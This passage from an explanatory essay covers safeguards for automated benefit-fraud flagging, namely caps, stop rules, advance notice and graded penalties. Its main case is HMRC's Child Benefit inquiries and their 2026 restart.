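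The rule is also useful for deciding when to raise a cap. Suppose the agency will accept at most five serious failures a week, such as honest claimants who reply on time and still lose a payment. The highest cap that its record supports is:

highest cap = failures accepted per week × *n* ÷ 3

After 200 cases without a serious failure, the agency could raise its cap from 50 to about 330 a week. After 1,000 such cases, it could raise the cap to about 1,670. It should count only closed cases, because an open one may still fail. It should also keep its stop rule in case a fault affects many people at once.

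### What collections of incidents can show

The AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann drew on, can't by itself show how often AI systems fail, because it doesn't count the systems that worked. It had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, including 279 added that year. Twenty incidents from 20 different benefit classifiers would mean that 80 percent of such classifiers had failed if agencies used 25 of them, but only 0.1 percent if they used 20,000.

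Even comparisons within the database can mislead. Hoffmann linked 89 incidents in a random sample of 200, or 45 percent, to AI failures such as errors, malfunctions and bias. The share of all AI harm caused by these failures may be different, because the press prefers striking stories, many harms never appear as a single event, and one entry may describe a single incident while another combines several. Hoffmann proposes mandatory incident reporting, which would give a fuller count of failures, but estimating a failure rate would also require a register of every system in use.

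Case collections are much better at showing how harm grows. In one of Hoffmann's cases, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English test for someone else. Applicants for British visas needed to pass the test. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, but they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government canceled visas and began deportations based on those results.

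Some people probably did cheat, and we can't tell from this case how often voice recognition fails. But the flag rate was absurdly high from the start, and having two people review each case did not stop the software. A system therefore needs a limit on its total number of flags as well as a check on each one.

A stop rule based on complaints works only if someone has to act on them. In another of Hoffmann's cases, an algorithm in Arkansas set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, so its calculations were wrong for more than 19 percent of the people in the program. Many recipients complained that their hours had fallen although their health hadn't changed, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

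### Giving notice before acting

The easiest control is often to show people a preliminary decision and the data behind it, and give them a simple way to point out mistakes before the decision takes effect. Caetano and colleagues call this preemptive contestability. In one of their examples, a camera system mistook the writing on someone's T-shirt for a number plate, and a motorist received a fine. The motorist had the photographs and got the fine removed with a call before paying anything.

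Notice also gives the agency time to find its own faults. If claimants have four weeks to reply and the agency finds a fault within three weeks, nobody loses a payment. If it takes 11 weeks, as it did at HMRC, only people flagged in the first seven weeks can have lost a payment by then. With a cap of 50 people a week, that is at most 350 people instead of 550.

The Detail reports that an internal HMRC document justified immediate suspension of payments as a way of protecting public funds and "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". Losing money does get people's attention, but it puts the most pressure on families who can least afford to wait, and an agency can send reminders by text or telephone instead.

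Notice works badly for one-off payments. If Dana's agency gave four weeks' warning before holding an advance, a thief with a stolen identity would take the money and disappear. A short hold that ends automatically, say after three days, would work better. Notice also doesn't help people whose letters go to an old address, so the agency should try another way to reach anyone who doesn't reply.

### Caps and automatic stops

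The software should enforce the cap. A target of 50 cases a week in a manager's email doesn't limit the total if staff can open 500 when they fall behind. The software should also log who raised the cap, when, and on what evidence.

A cap can be expensive during a wave of organized fraud. If a gang submits 1,000 false requests for £400 each in one week and the agency can hold only 200, at least £320,000 will get through. The agency could let a senior official lift the cap after officers have checked a random sample of the flagged requests and found that nearly all are fraudulent. The exception would have to end after a few days, because a permanent one for "emergencies" would soon leave the agency with no cap.

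An automatic stop limits how long a fault lasts. The simplest version pauses the system when the share of cases it flags is far outside the normal range. If ETS had paused its software whenever it flagged more than 20 percent of a week's tests, ETS would almost certainly have had to check the software in the first week.

A second kind of stop rule depends on how many actions are wrong. Suppose Dana's agency stops 50 payments a week, independent officers promptly review all of them, and normally 10 percent are wrong. The agency pauses the software if the officers find ten or more errors in a week. If the share of errors rises to 30 percent, there is about a 96 percent chance that the agency will pause the software in the first week. Even when the error rate is normal, random variation will trigger the rule a little more than once a year, so the agency has to plan for unnecessary pauses.

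The rule is slower if the agency waits for claimants to prove their eligibility. HMRC's experience also shows that telephone calls are a difficult signal to use. Weekly calls were about 10 percent of open inquiries in mid-August 2025, fell to 4 percent in mid-September, and rose to 13 percent in the week of 29 September. A rule that stopped new inquiries at 12 percent would have spared about 14,000 claimants an immediate suspension, but that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. A threshold of 9 percent would have stopped the rollout in its third week.

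Someone also needs the authority to keep the system off. HMRC had no single senior official responsible for the Child Benefit exercise, according to the National Audit Office. Caetano and colleagues describe a similar gap at Australian lenders, where errors in automated systems persisted for a significant period because no accountable person noticed or properly corrected them. Whoever can restart the software should not have a savings target that depends on it.

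### Limiting the harm to each person

Caps and stops limit how many people a fault reaches, while graded penalties limit how much it harms each person, because each more severe step requires stronger evidence. At Dana's agency, the label alone might trigger only a letter. If Dana doesn't reply, the agency could hold a quarter of the payment. An officer would have to find evidence of an overpayment before stopping the rest, and evidence of intent before imposing a fine.

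If the software could hold only a quarter of each £800 payment, the bound in the opening example would fall from £160,000 to £40,000. But dishonest claimants would keep more money while the agency works through the steps, and some may find the early steps easy to ignore. In Michigan, failing to respond could by itself lead to a penalty of several times the benefit. This was a strong deterrent, but it also punished people for not seeing a message.

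Labels should also expire, because a flag meant to start one review can otherwise follow someone for years. A suspicion might end after 90 days unless an officer renews it based on new evidence, and every copy should carry the same expiry date. The drawbacks are that officers have to re-examine some real frauds and that a patient fraudster could wait for a label to lapse. A finding that an officer has confirmed from documents can reasonably last longer than an unchecked score.

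A clearance can work in the same way. If an officer has cleared Dana's irregular earnings, the agency could block further flags for that reason for a year, which would stop the same mistake from affecting Dana twelve times. In a September 2026 letter, Marks told MPs that HMRC was working on similar steps to prevent families from being investigated again for the same residency risk. At current rates, a year's exemption would cost about £2,000 for each cleared family of average size that then emigrated and kept claiming.

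### How HMRC restarted the Child Benefit checks

HMRC resumed opening inquiries in March 2026 with most of these controls in place. It no longer suspended payments at the start of an inquiry. Families had at least a month to reply. If they didn't, HMRC could suspend their payments, and they had another month to send evidence.

HMRC also tried to flag fewer eligible families. It restored the payroll check at the start of the process and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the flight data. It excluded children born after the parent's absence and people from Northern Ireland who had traveled to the Republic. It waited until April to include other travelers from Northern Ireland, when their rate of ineligible claims proved similar to the rest of the UK's.

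Eligible families could more easily prove that they qualified. The longest form in the first rollout had 73 questions, and the new initial form has 15, many of which apply only to certain groups. HMRC asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four, no longer required letters from schools and doctors, and, from April, let people upload documents.

HMRC capped new inquiries at 50 a week for the first weeks, then raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked every case. Staff also phoned and texted families to ask whether they understood the letters, which should expose a confusing form much sooner than waiting for complaints would.

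HMRC expects a suspension under the new process to last up to about five weeks before a final decision. For a family with two children, that is about £225 in suspended payments. The harm can be greater, because HMRC ends the claims of people who never reply and can then demand repayment. This could happen to an eligible parent who is in hospital or whose letters go astray. A call or visit before the final decision would make losses beyond the five weeks' payments less likely.

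### What the restart has achieved

By 27 July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new inquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39 percent in the first rollout. The improvement is smaller than it seems, because the first rollout's share would have been about the same if HMRC had done the payroll check first. But eligible families tend to answer sooner, so the final share of ineligible claims in the new rollout could be well above half.

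More importantly, most wrongly flagged families who reply within a month should now keep their payments throughout. HMRC hasn't published how many eligible families' payments it has suspended since March, which would be a better test of the new process than the share of ineligible claims.

HMRC also seems to have expanded quickly, judging by the number of inquiries. A cap of 50 a week until mid-April and 100 a week until the end of June would have allowed only about 1,450 by then, so HMRC must have opened several hundred a week in July or raised the cap earlier. It had closed only 16 percent of the new cases by late July. HMRC has since ended its period of extra checks, and Marks's letter doesn't mention a weekly limit for the next phase.

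### What the limits cost

According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the first rollout did not strike the right balance between detecting fraud and managing the effects on claimants. Figures from both rollouts give a rough idea of what a better balance would cost.

A month's notice would have cost HMRC less than 3 percent of its estimated savings from the first rollout. A lasting cap would cost more. For each ineligible family it finds six months later, HMRC pays out about £1,000 extra, or £10 million for 10,000 families, though it can try to recover the money. Checking every case twice also takes staff away from other inquiries.

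Those losses are a good reason to raise a cap of 50 eventually, but not to start without one. A tight cap for two months would have delayed HMRC's savings slightly, and it could have exposed the missing payroll check and the Northern Irish errors while only a few hundred families were involved. An agency should always give notice where payments are regular, start with a low cap, and raise it as cases close without serious failures.

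HMRC will soon have to decide whether to return to a low cap. It is considering a longer search period for absences from the UK because savings are likely to fall short of the original forecast. An unplanned extension of that period from 12 months to five years was one of the three changes that caused the problems in 2025. This time HMRC promises safeguards, including a check that the absence didn't come before the family's claim.

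The board that oversees this data sharing now asks departments once a year to declare any changes to their process. That is an improvement, but the first rollout did its damage in three months, so an annual check could easily come too late. Repeating the whole assessment after every small change, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a letter, would be wasteful and might lead staff to avoid useful repairs. But a longer search period changes who gets flagged, so HMRC should return to 50 cases a week for the newly included families and record their results separately until enough of those cases have closed.
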